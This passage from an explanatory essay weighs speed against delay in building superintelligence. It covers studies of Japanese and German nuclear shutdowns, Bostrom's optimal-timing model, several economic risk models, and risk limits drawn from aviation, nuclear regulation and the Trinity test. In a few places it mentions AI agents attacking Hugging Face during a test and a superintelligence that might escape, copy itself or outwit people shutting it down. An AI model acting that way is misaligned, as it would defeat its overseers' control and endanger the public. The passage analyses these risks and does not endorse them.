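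A government deciding whether to close reactors needs a different comparison, because closing them could only prevent deaths in future accidents, and the study does not estimate those deaths. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019), an earlier draft of the study, concluded that the shutdown had done "more harm than good", a phrase missing from the later version. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the shutdown killed many people.

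*Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) found that extreme temperatures caused more deaths in Japanese prefectures with higher targets for saving electricity, particularly in summer. Neidell and colleagues, who found no clear effect of heat, suggest that energy-saving campaigns changed people's behaviour in hot weather more than prices did.

### Coal in place of nuclear power in Germany

Germany reacted to Fukushima by closing about half of its nuclear capacity in 2011. In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) trained a machine-learning model on hourly records from 2010 to 2019 to predict each plant's output under given conditions, such as demand and fuel prices, then ran it with and without the closures. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost power, even after allowing for faster investment in renewables. They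 estimated that the closures cost society between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly because air pollution from burning fossil fuels raised the risk of death.

Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the closures worthwhile. A rough calculation shows why. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, with well-known meltdowns at three plants (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima), or about one per 5,000 reactor-years. At that rate, ten reactors of average safety would have about a 1 in 500 chance of such an accident each year. For the closures to be worth their cost, an accident would have to cost between €1.5 trillion and €4 trillion, compared with a German GDP of less than €3 trillion in 2011.

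Even so, 81% of respondents supported the policy in a 2015 survey. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) suggests that people notice the danger of a nuclear accident but can't easily trace a death from polluted air to a particular power station. Accelerationists expect people to similarly overlook patients who die waiting for a cure.

### How far the comparison goes

The German calculation works because nuclear power has a long record and the harm it can do has a plausible upper limit. Neidell and colleagues accept that a meltdown can be catastrophic, but even Chernobyl left the rest of the world able to learn from it. Superintelligence has no operating record, and its worst outcome is extinction, so someone who takes the precautionary position can accept every number in both studies and still reject the inference from nuclear power to superintelligence.

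The kind of delay also differs, because Japan and Germany switched off working plants that households depended on, while postponing a stronger model leaves existing AI services running. A closer parallel to the plant shutdowns would be withdrawing a medical AI system that hospitals already use. Neidell and colleagues make a similar distinction for nuclear power between keeping an old plant open, which costs little, and building a new one, which costs a great deal.

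Accelerationists reply that officials thought the nuclear danger was exceptional too. Some members of the ethics commission that advised the German government in 2011 held that a nuclear disaster could do such vast and lasting harm that nobody should weigh it against ordinary risks. If Jarvis and colleagues are right, refusing to weigh the risks was an expensive mistake. Supporters of an AI pause now make a similar argument and seem just as sincere.

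Because of this reply, supporters of precaution need to explain how AI differs from earlier technologies, not just call it "exceptional". Their explanation is that a reactor cannot copy itself or outwit the people trying to shut it down. The two sides mainly disagree about whether superintelligence could do so, and deaths from cold weather in Japan have no bearing on that question. The reply is weaker as evidence that AI is safe, partly because the historical record can include false alarms about extinction but not a correct warning that went unheeded, since nobody would be left to look back on it.

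### Does a slowdown help the market leaders?

Accelerationists also distrust the companies that call for caution. In 2023 Andreessen warned of regulatory capture, which a June 2023 Fortune article describes as wealthy companies designing rules that only they could meet. Altman said he also opposed regulatory capture, although he recommended licences for AI systems above a certain capability. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

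EconoTimes describes how a slowdown could help the leading companies. It might delay stricter laws such as the Sanders-Casar bill. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could stop smaller competitors from catching up, especially Chinese ones such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The leaders would also have time to earn back what they spent on existing models, and could blame a safety pause if progress stalled for other reasons.

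A writer for Hot Air, a partisan American site, claims that the outside evaluators in Amodei's plan would come from organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. He also quotes an allegation that Anthropic circulated sample legislation defining frontier models as those trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations, about a hundredth of what today's most advanced models need. A threshold that low would cover companies far behind the leaders, whereas Amodei says the rules he supports apply entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies. Neither allegation has been independently confirmed, but both are easy to check against the evaluators' accounts and the text of the sample legislation.

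Who benefits from a slowdown depends largely on its form. A limit on only the most capable models hurts the leaders most, since everyone else can keep catching up. But a costly licence for any sizeable model protects them, because a large company can spread the expense over far more revenue. The suspicion of self-interest would be stronger if a company backed broad licensing but resisted limits on its own next model, or asked others to stop while it carried on. It would be weaker if the company supported rules that restricted the leaders first and made real sacrifices before any law required it to.

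So far the evidence is mixed. Anthropic's six-week postponement of training was a real sacrifice if the company was otherwise ready to start. One critic quoted by Hot Air thinks Anthropic just missed its schedule, which outsiders can't check. Musk also supported Amodei's call, which is hard to explain if the plan only protects leaders, because his company xAI is not generally considered the leader. But a company that is behind may welcome time to catch up.

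Accelerationists have financial interests too. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, which would bear part of the cost of new rules. A financial motive on either side is a good reason to check claims carefully, but it doesn't make them false.

### Accepting the risk and still preferring speed

Some accelerationists accept that AI poses dangers. Andreessen dismisses the idea of an AI takeover, but he agrees that AI makes cybercrime and other harmful acts easier. He proposes using AI to build defences, such as systems that let people prove that they and their content are real. The Trump administration's 2025 plan calls for research into controlling AI and for tests of whether frontier models endanger national security, which implies that officials see some risk. Thiel also takes existential risks seriously, but he fears the political response to them.

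The founders of e/acc differ from all of these in their values. They wrote that they had no particular allegiance to biological life as the form intelligence takes. Someone with that view could agree that machines may replace people but not consider that a catastrophe. Most people would consider it one, including most of those who want faster cures.

New evidence of danger should change the minds of people who prefer speed because they think the catastrophe scenarios are mistaken, but it may do much less to persuade those who already accept the risk. Someone who thinks a catastrophe quite likely can oppose a pause without contradicting themselves if they expect it to make little difference, or expect a rival to use the time to build something worse. To change that person's mind, supporters of a pause would have to show that the time gained would make AI safer.

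## Which assumptions decide between speed and delay?

Someone who expects superintelligence to be dangerous can still want it soon, if waiting does great harm and makes it little safer. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) quantifies this trade-off for people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient with fatal heart disease. The patient may die during surgery, but refusing it is also dangerous, and the patient could die in any month spent waiting for a better surgeon.

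### Now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He takes the average person to have 40 years left without it, since life expectancy worldwide is about 73 and the median age a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that new medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises average life expectancy when

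(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. The threshold is so high because 1,400 years is 35 times as long as 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%. Bostrom has since stressed that the 97% figure is only about raising life expectancy and doesn't mean such a risk is acceptable.

### When to stop waiting

The choice changes if people can also launch later, after more safety research. Let P be the chance that a launch kills everyone, and r the yearly rate at which safety work shrinks P. Let m<sub>0</sub> be today's yearly chance of dying, 1/40 or 2.5%, and m<sub>1</sub> the yearly chance after a successful launch, 1/1,400.

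Waiting lowers the risk at a rate of r × P a year. In that year a person also has a chance m<sub>0</sub> of dying before the launch, which costs them the long life only if the launch would have worked, so the loss is m<sub>0</sub> × (1 − P). Against this loss, they get to live through the year of waiting, and one year is worth 1/1,400 of the long life, or m<sub>1</sub>. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

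r × P > m<sub>0</sub> × (1 − P) − m<sub>1</sub>

The left side is the benefit of another year's safety work and the right side is the cost of another year's delay. Solving for P gives the risk at which people should stop waiting and launch:

P* = (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>) / (m<sub>0</sub> + r)

Suppose a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, which makes r about 0.105. At first, waiting adds about 29.5 years of life expectancy per year of delay and subtracts 27. After eight months, the risk has fallen to 18.6% and the gain and loss are both about 27.5, so this is the best time to launch. If the risk had started at 50%, the best delay would have been 9.4 years, but the risk at launch would still have been 18.6%. A higher starting risk lengthens the wait without changing the risk accepted at launch.

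The exact launch date matters little in the first case. Launching immediately gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years, and waiting the ideal eight months gives 1,121.

The pace of safety research has a less obvious effect. If research removes 90% of the risk each year, someone starting from 20% should wait 1.3 years, because the danger soon becomes slight. If it removes only 1% a year, the same person should launch at once, because waiting achieves so little. Long waits make sense only when the risk starts very high and falls slowly. At 95% and 1% a year, the formula gives 31 years. (Bostrom's published table has 14.3, which a reader identified as a misprint.)

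### Discounting and the value of a very long life

So far, a year of life in the year 3000 has counted as much as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, and Bostrom allows for this with a discount rate of 3% a year. The 1,400-year life is then worth about 33 of today's years and the 40-year life about 18, so the break-even risk in the now-or-never choice drops from 97% to 44%. The 97% figure, the most quoted in the debate, therefore depends on valuing all years equally.

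If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, the break-even risk rises again, to 72%. A better future also makes people more impatient to reach it, but only up to a point. In the example where safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, even an infinitely good future wouldn't justify launching immediately at a risk above about 34%, because waiting would give people a better chance of reaching that future.

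Most people also seem to value extra years less the more they already have. Few would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails. Bostrom models this with a standard curve from health economics, which makes the people in his model somewhat more cautious. The table shows how the waits change as he adds each assumption, assuming safety research removes 10% of the risk each year.

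| Assumptions | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% yearly discount | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Discount, and life becomes twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| The same, and extra years count for less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

These are averages, and people's interests differ. If all years count equally, someone with five years to live would gain from an immediate launch at any risk up to about 65%. Someone with 60 years left would want to wait until the risk fell to 13%, which would take four years if it started at 20%. Many moral theories give extra weight to people who are badly off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because the old and sick have less to lose and cannot wait for better odds, while the poor have more to gain.

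One view of fairness favors delay instead. It holds that 70 years is a full life and more adds little, so a launch mainly endangers young people who haven't had their share. Bostrom rejects this view, citing a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people want to go on living, but it can't show how much anyone would value their thousandth year.

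### Reach the capability fast, then pause

Safety research probably won't proceed at a constant rate. Before superintelligence exists, researchers must study weaker systems and guess what will carry over. Once a developer has a system ready to launch, researchers can test it and use it to help with their research. Bostrom expects fast progress at that stage, until the easier problems are solved.

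One of his scenarios starts with the system already built. Safety work then reduces the remaining risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years after that, and 2% from then on. On these figures, 30% of the risk is gone in under four months and nearly half within 16 months, but the next five years remove less than a quarter of what is left. People should pause for under four months if the starting risk is 5%, and for about 16 months if it is 20% or 50%.

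If most of the safety gains come after the system exists, it can make sense to hurry towards it and then pause before launch, advice Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose superintelligence is five years away, the risk starts at 20%, and safety work reduces it by 5% a year until then. If nobody can speed this up, developers should pause for about nine months once the system is built and launch at a risk of roughly 9.4%. If they could have the system today, they should take it, pause for 16 months and launch at about 10.5%. They would accept about one more percentage point of risk to launch four and a half years sooner.

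The advice is only as reliable as the guess about when safety research goes fastest. The recommended pauses of four months, 16 months and just over six years end exactly when one assumed stage of that research gives way to a slower one, so different guesses about the stages would give different pauses.

The scenarios also assume that a finished system does no harm while researchers study it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did so during a test. If a superintelligence could escape in the same way, or thieves could steal its weights, much of the danger would come before launch, and building the system faster would bring that danger sooner. The scenarios also require a developer willing to pause when it has the most valuable product in the world and rivals are close behind.

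Bostrom also models tests that give imperfect information. The starting risk is unknown and equally likely to be any of seven levels from 1% to 99%, and the system is tested each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe fails a test 30% of the time. The best plan is then to let the test results determine when to launch, instead of fixing a date in advance. In the scenario above, this plan lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6% and lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to just over 5. Bostrom notes that tests are useful only if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

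He thinks a badly run pause could be worse than none. It could come too early and discredit later warnings, or push the work towards less careful developers. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that capabilities jump when it ends. The pause could also become permanent. He is most attracted to a pause in which a leading developer uses up its own lead on extra precautions, because it ends by itself when a rival catches up. That lead is currently a few months at most, far short of the 16 months in his scenario. By his reasoning, Anthropic's 14-day hold on finished models is better timed than its six-week postponement of training.

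### Do future people count?

Bostrom counts only people who are alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. On an impersonal view, people who could live later count too, and extinction is far worse than the deaths of eight billion people because it also prevents every later generation.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström attacks this choice. He names Bostrom among his main influences on AI, but finds the choice out of character for a philosopher whose earlier work stressed the enormous number of people who could live in the far future. He also objects that some of Bostrom's calculations favour an immediate launch at a 95% risk of catastrophe. They do so only if safety research achieves nothing and the future is not discounted. With a 3% discount rate, the same case favours never launching.

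In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, a reader tested how much the restriction matters. He kept Bostrom's model but supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. In the example where the risk starts at 20%, the wait would grow from eight months to 11 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 18.6% to about 6%. People could still expect to live about 1,000 years.

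Bostrom left the impersonal calculation for later, but a rough version is easy. Suppose that only humanity's survival matters and that a successful launch would end all other threats to it. The only danger in waiting is then the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, which replaces m<sub>0</sub>, while m<sub>1</sub> becomes zero. If that chance is 0.1% and safety work still removes 10% of the launch risk each year, people should launch when the risk from launching has fallen to about 0.9%. If the risk starts at 20%, the wait is 29 years. If the yearly chance of extinction from other causes is 1% instead, the wait is about eight years.

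Another reader pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom lets the risk represent the expected share of people who die. A 97% chance that everyone dies then counts the same as the certain death of 97% of people, with very long lives for the rest. The reader thought almost everyone would find the certain deaths monstrous, and that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should find the gamble worse, because it could leave no survivors. Bostrom replied that his later versions account for more of what matters, and that killing people at random may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same.

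He also said he treats the person-affecting view as only one part of a sensible outlook, worth working out separately. He added that governments come closer to this view than to the impersonal one, since they spend far more on present citizens than on distant generations. Critics replied that governments plan nuclear waste storage centuries ahead. Both points can be right, because a government can care less about future people without being indifferent to whether there are any.

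### Consent and what the model leaves out

Häggström thinks that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a step, and complains that the paper never mentions consent. Bostrom replied on the forum that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform a choice whoever makes it, as it can for a patient considering surgery. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it leaves open who may impose the risk on everyone else.

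Jan Kulveit, another participant, objected that a count of healthy years misses things people want, such as happy lives for their children or a world that doesn't end. Bostrom replied that the paper does consider people's love for their relatives. Concern for children favours a later launch and concern for parents an earlier one, and he expects the two to roughly cancel out. He conceded that the wish for the world not to end belongs in the impersonal analysis he had put off.

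The model also leaves out fates worse than death. A reader suggested that the powerful might use an obedient superintelligence to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Someone who feared such servitude more than extinction would accept less risk than the formula allows.

Bostrom's benefits also depend on nearly everyone getting the treatments soon. If only 3,000 billionaires got the 1,400-year lives, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours.

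Other ways of extending life could make waiting much less harmful. Bostrom considers a sharp fall in death rates before the launch. In the scenario described above, this lengthens the pause from 16 months to just over six years when the risk starts at 50%. With a discount rate of 1.5%, the pause becomes about 15 years. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a fall is, which one reader found strange in a paper that models safety research so closely. Others asked about cryonics, which means freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would favour a later launch, but he noted that very few people choose cryonics and that longevity research has been slow.

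Häggström calls the restriction to living people a "deniability clause". He expects that if anyone objects to the reckless advice, Bostrom can say he was only working out what one view implies. The paper does say that it supports no particular policy, but its slogans can spread without its qualifications. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), a post on an economics blog, quoted the abstract, which opens with the surgery comparison and mentions the restriction only in the phrase "person-affecting stance".

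### Three economic models

Bostrom assumes that the danger comes once, at the launch of superintelligence. Economists have mostly studied dangers that last as long as people use a technology, so delay has different effects in their models than in his.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones supposes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction while it runs. Society can switch it off at any time, keep its gains and end the danger. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

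10% > 1% × v

Jones starts with v, the value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption, at 6, so AI is worth running at first. But v rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra goods. In the model, they should stop running AI when v reaches 10.

How long people should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, they should run it for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a 33% chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after about four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and have taken a total risk of about 4%. At a yearly risk of 2%, they shouldn't start in either case.

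Jones finds a large exception when AI also reduces ordinary deaths. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra possessions do, so people who already have plenty may still accept a considerable risk of extinction to get them. His results therefore support Bostrom on one point, that the case for taking large risks depends much more on medicine than on wealth.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, comes closer to the accelerationist view. In its model, each level of technology carries some yearly risk of catastrophe, which society can reduce by giving up consumption. Because richer societies are willing to give up more for safety, the risk can rise at first and later fall. Faster growth helps by bringing the safer period closer and shortening the time spent at each dangerous level. For example, at a yearly risk of 0.5%, the chance of survival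 is 74% if society takes 60 years to pass through these levels and 86% if it takes 30.

The argument for speed assumes that growth speeds up safety along with everything else. That assumption fails in a race that improves AI's capabilities faster than anyone's ability to control them. The benefit of shortening the dangerous period also disappears if the risk comes from each step forward rather than each year. Taking the same steps in half the time would then double the yearly risk and leave the total unchanged.

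Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman consider a less extreme danger in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology makes firms more productive but may turn out to be harmful, and some industries that have adopted it may then be unable to give it up. People learn about the danger over time. For example, if the technology initially has a 20% chance of being harmful, and any harm would appear at a rate of 10% a year, ten years without harm lowers that chance to about 8%.

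They conclude that adoption should start slowly and speed up as confidence grows. If the possible damage rises with the technology's productivity, it can be better to adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly, because a disaster would destroy more. Private firms adopt too quickly when other people bear part of the damage. The model describes the use of a technology across an economy and doesn't include extinction. It also barely covers dangers that give no warning until it is too late.

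| Model | When the danger comes | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Once, at launch | Usually wait months or a few years |
| Jones | Every year that AI runs | Run AI for about 4.5 or 40 years, depending on the value of extra wealth |
| Aschenbrenner and Trammell | Every year at a given level of technology | Faster growth usually lowers the total risk |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | At an unknown time, if the technology is harmful | Adopt slowly at first, then faster |

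The newer models by Gan and by Koh and Sanguanmoo combine some of these features, but both still require guessing how productive safety research would be.

### Where the two positions part

The assumptions also interact, so two people who agree that safety research is very slow can draw opposite conclusions from it. Suppose again that the risk starts at 20%, but that safety research removes only 1% of the remaining risk each year. If only living people count, Bostrom's formula favours launching at once, because they would die before the research made much difference. If only humanity's survival matters and other threats add 0.1% risk a year, the rough version above gives a wait of about 79 years.

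Evidence can't settle whose interests should count, though it can show what people think. In surveys of more than 2,500 people in Britain and the United States, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) found that most didn't regard extinction as uniquely bad compared with a disaster that nearly wiped humanity out. More did when asked to consider the long-term consequences. The other assumptions are about facts, but for most, the best evidence comes from other technologies or from much weaker AI.

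| Assumption | Evidence so far | Precautionary answer | Accelerationist answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts | A moral question; survey answers change with the prompt | Future generations too, and people who never agreed to the risk | Mainly people alive now, especially the sick; for the founders of e/acc, intelligence in any form |
| How large and soon the benefits are | None yet from superintelligence; trials and factories slow new medicines | Large, but most can wait, and weaker AI can provide some of them | Vast and urgent, since about 170,000 people die every day |
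| How fast safety improves during a delay | Nobody has measured it; the 2026 incidents led to fixes but exposed gaps | Too slowly to keep up with capabilities, so development must stop or wait | Faster if developers build and use the systems they need to understand |
| Whether the risk comes once or every year | Today's models already cause incidents each year; a stronger one could add a new danger at once | Mainly once, with no second attempt | Every year without superintelligence also brings deaths and other threats |
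| Whether people would use a delay well | Biologists agreed on safeguards during the Asilomar pause; Japan's reactor closures cost lives | Yes, if binding rules also stop rivals | No, because China would carry on or the enforcers would keep their power |

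## How much risk is acceptable, and who may accept it?

In Bostrom's main example, people launch superintelligence at an 18.6% risk of killing everyone. In a rough version where only humanity's survival matters, they still launch at a risk of about 0.9%. Regulators of aircraft, reactors and chemical plants set far lower limits, and they do so before anyone asks to run a particular machine.

### Limits in other industries

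Under American aviation rules, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour, according to Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years would fly 90 million hours in total. At the maximum allowed probability, the fleet would have about a 9% chance of at least one such failure over those 30 years.

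Nuclear regulators measure risk per reactor-year, or one reactor operating for one year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for serious damage to a reactor's core is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Up to 2011, about one plant had a meltdown for every 5,000 reactor-years worldwide. That is twice the benchmark rate, though the record includes Chernobyl, which American regulators had not approved.

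British safety limits apply to the risk each person faces. A nuclear plant's risk is unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year, and "broadly acceptable" if that chance is below 1 in a million. Risktec, a consultancy, lists the same two figures for hazardous industries in general, with an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 for workers. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's safety regulator, chose the workers' limit because it was close to the risk that high-risk groups already faced.

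Above the upper limit, companies must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost, according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*. Between the two limits, they must make it "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safety measures until the cost of another would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. For example, a measure that costs £1 million and prevents an expected £800,000 of harm would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but a company whose risk falls between the limits would probably still have to take it.

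Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators had copied their risk limits from other industries or countries, while some had looked at risks people already accept, such as driving. Shipping regulators tried a more systematic calculation. They estimated how much benefit aviation produces for each death, measuring benefit by company revenue, and applied that ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits, because a scientific discovery can be worth far more to the public than to the company that made it.

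### Accidents that kill many people at once

A limit on each person's risk treats 1,000 separate deaths like one accident that kills 1,000 people. Many regulators therefore also limit how often accidents may kill a given number of people. Suppose a regulator allows accidents that kill 10 people to happen once every 1,000 years. To keep the expected deaths equal, the regulator would allow accidents that kill 1,000 people only once every 100,000 years. A regulator who thinks a large disaster is worse than the same number of separate deaths might allow them only once every 10 million years.

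One reason to be stricter is that a disaster does damage beyond the individual deaths. It can overwhelm hospitals, destroy trust in an industry, or ruin a town that would have recovered from the same losses spread over decades. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* cites the public reaction to a major disaster as an example of why regulators must consider society's concerns as well as individual risk.

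Regulators disagree widely about how strict to be. Koessler and colleagues cite two limits on the yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people. A British limit for transporting dangerous substances is 1 in a million, while a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 1 in 100 billion. The Swiss limit is 100,000 times stricter, which the difference in activities alone hardly explains.

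### Extending the limits to extinction

About 8 billion people are alive, so a yearly extinction risk of one in 8 billion means one expected death a year. This risk is a natural starting point for a limit, since few people would call an activity harmless if it were certain to kill someone every year.

The physicist Adrian Kent used this reasoning to criticise a safety assessment. Around 2000, some people feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven, near New York, might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. One group also argued from astronomical evidence that the risk was below 1 in 50 million over the collider's ten-year life, and called this a safe bound. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied that bound by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120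 expected deaths. He thought nobody would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The head of a panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called the multiplication "absurd". But anyone who rejects the multiplication has to explain why a death matters less when everyone else dies too.

Kent stressed that the figure was an upper bound and that the true risk could be zero. He then derived a stricter limit from British radiation rules, which allowed at most a 1 in a million yearly chance of an event that would kill about five people, or 0.000005 expected deaths a year. Applying the same limit on expected deaths to an extinction that would kill 6 billion people gives a maximum risk of about 10<sup>−15</sup> a year. If the 10<sup>17</sup> people who might live over the next billion years are also counted, the limit falls to 10<sup>−22</sup>.

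He also discusses the view that a new danger is acceptable if it is smaller than those we already face. One existing danger is a ten-kilometre asteroid, which might wipe out humanity and hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. The table applies each of these rules to a world of 8 billion people. Because extinction kills everyone, each person's risk of dying in one is the same as the risk that it happens.

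| Rule | Highest yearly risk of extinction | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| British upper limit for a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| British "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 |
| No more than the risk of a ten-kilometre asteroid | 1 in 100 million | 80 |
| One expected death a year | 1 in 8 billion | 1 |
| Kent's limit, counting only living people | 10<sup>−15</sup> | 0.000008 |

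The British individual limits look absurdly lax here because their authors had local accidents in mind.

People inside AI companies have given much higher estimates. In September 2025 Amodei put the chance of AI going really badly at 25%, though he gave no date and did not mean only extinction. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. That is about 1% a year, or more than 80 million times the limit of one expected death.

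That comparison can mislead, mainly because it ignores benefits. Suppose superintelligence would prevent a third of the world's 60 million deaths each year, as in the earlier example of delayed cures. The 20 million lives saved each year would equal the expected deaths from a yearly extinction risk of 0.25%. Someone who counts only living people, and counts every death equally, could accept any risk below that. Hubinger's figure is about four times this limit, compared with 80 million times the limit that ignored benefits. Kent accepts that benefits can justify a looser limit, but adds that they make a risk worth taking rather than negligible, so anyone who relies on them should say so.

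The numbers also come from different kinds of evidence. Aircraft engineers can reach one in a billion by combining independent systems with measured failure rates, so that all of them would have to fail at once. No one has measured failure rates for the parts of a superintelligence, and Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement. Even if his estimate were a thousand times too high, the risk would be ten times the level that British regulators call broadly acceptable for one person.

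Taken literally, a risk limit of one in 8 billion amounts to a ban, because nobody could show that a system met it. Even a slight chance of a flaw in the safety argument would add more risk than that.

### Compton's three in a million

The best-known limit on the risk of ending the world supposedly governed the first atomic test, Trinity, on 16 July 1945. Three years earlier, the physicist Edward Teller had wondered whether the heat of an atomic explosion could start a fusion reaction in the air's nitrogen that would spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the laboratory at Los Alamos, took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton. In an interview with Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe recalled calculating that the reaction was "incredibly unlikely".

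The number first appeared in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton for The American Weekly. According to Nautilus's summary of her account, Compton decided that the project should go ahead only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million, and the calculated risk was supposedly slightly lower. Some later versions, including Horgan's, give one in three million, which is nine times smaller. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million risk meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

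Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation would have produced such a figure. In the Los Alamos analysis, written up in 1946, Teller and two colleagues compared how fast hot air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy as radiation. The losses were always at least 1.6 times the gains, even on assumptions chosen to exaggerate the danger. This ratio is a physical safety margin, and the analysis does not convert it into a probability. Teller and his colleagues ended by calling for more work, because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

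Bethe once wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. When asked again in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the figure up. Kent thinks Compton probably did give Buck the figure, since he never corrected her. Either way, the record shows that physicists noticed a possible catastrophe, checked it and ruled it out on physical grounds before the test. There is little reason to believe they calculated a probability and compared it with an agreed limit.

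Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits the Manhattan Project scientists with taking seriously the danger that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but criticises how they checked it. Wartime secrecy ruled out outside review, and the scientists had a strong reason to want the bomb to go ahead. He thinks a second team should have repeated the analysis independently and another should have looked for the best arguments against proceeding. He also doubts that one country, let alone a handful of its scientists, was entitled to decide for humanity that the checks were good enough.

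### Risk thresholds for AI

*Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025), a blog post, quotes the physicist Max Tegmark asking AI companies to calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of superintelligence. Compton's colleagues apparently never did the equivalent calculation. Tegmark expects that if several companies agreed on a figure, this would create the political will for global safety rules. Publishing the calculations would at least show each company's assumptions. But agreement would prove little if the companies shared the same blind spots, as they seem to have done before the incidents of 2026.

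Koessler and colleagues propose giving such estimates a more limited role. They define a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, such as the highest acceptable increase in the chance of a deadly biological attack. A company or regulator would first set this threshold, then trace how a model could cause that harm and work out what level of ability would push the risk over the limit. That level becomes a capability threshold, at which stated safeguards become compulsory.

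Suppose a regulator allows a model to add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills thousands. If ten groups a year would try to use the model for such an attack, the model can raise each group's chance of success by at most 1 in 100,000. If tests suggest the model would raise that chance by 1 in 1,000, the safeguards have to stop 99 of every 100 attempts.

A laboratory can test how well a model answers questions about biology, but estimates of the number of groups and their chances of success are largely guesses. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now and use risk thresholds to help set them. They would give risk thresholds a more direct role if risk estimates became more reliable.

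Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it found was acceptable, but it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask separate assessors about each step of an attack, so that no assessor can easily steer the overall risk estimate.

Regulators must also decide what the limit covers. American rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast, which regulators replaced with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined. AI also needs a limit on total risk. If society accepts a total risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, and five developers each release four frontier models a year, each release can add only 1 in 200,000 if they share it equally. If each company counted only the risk its own model added to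 the risk from rivals' models, every company could call its share small while the total kept growing.

Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimate claim to set limits on acceptable risk. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to define thresholds, which could be based on either capabilities or risk. In Gan's 2026 scenario, a regulator sets a monthly limit, but even if a limit can be enforced, the people exposed to the risk might not accept it.

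### Who can consent?

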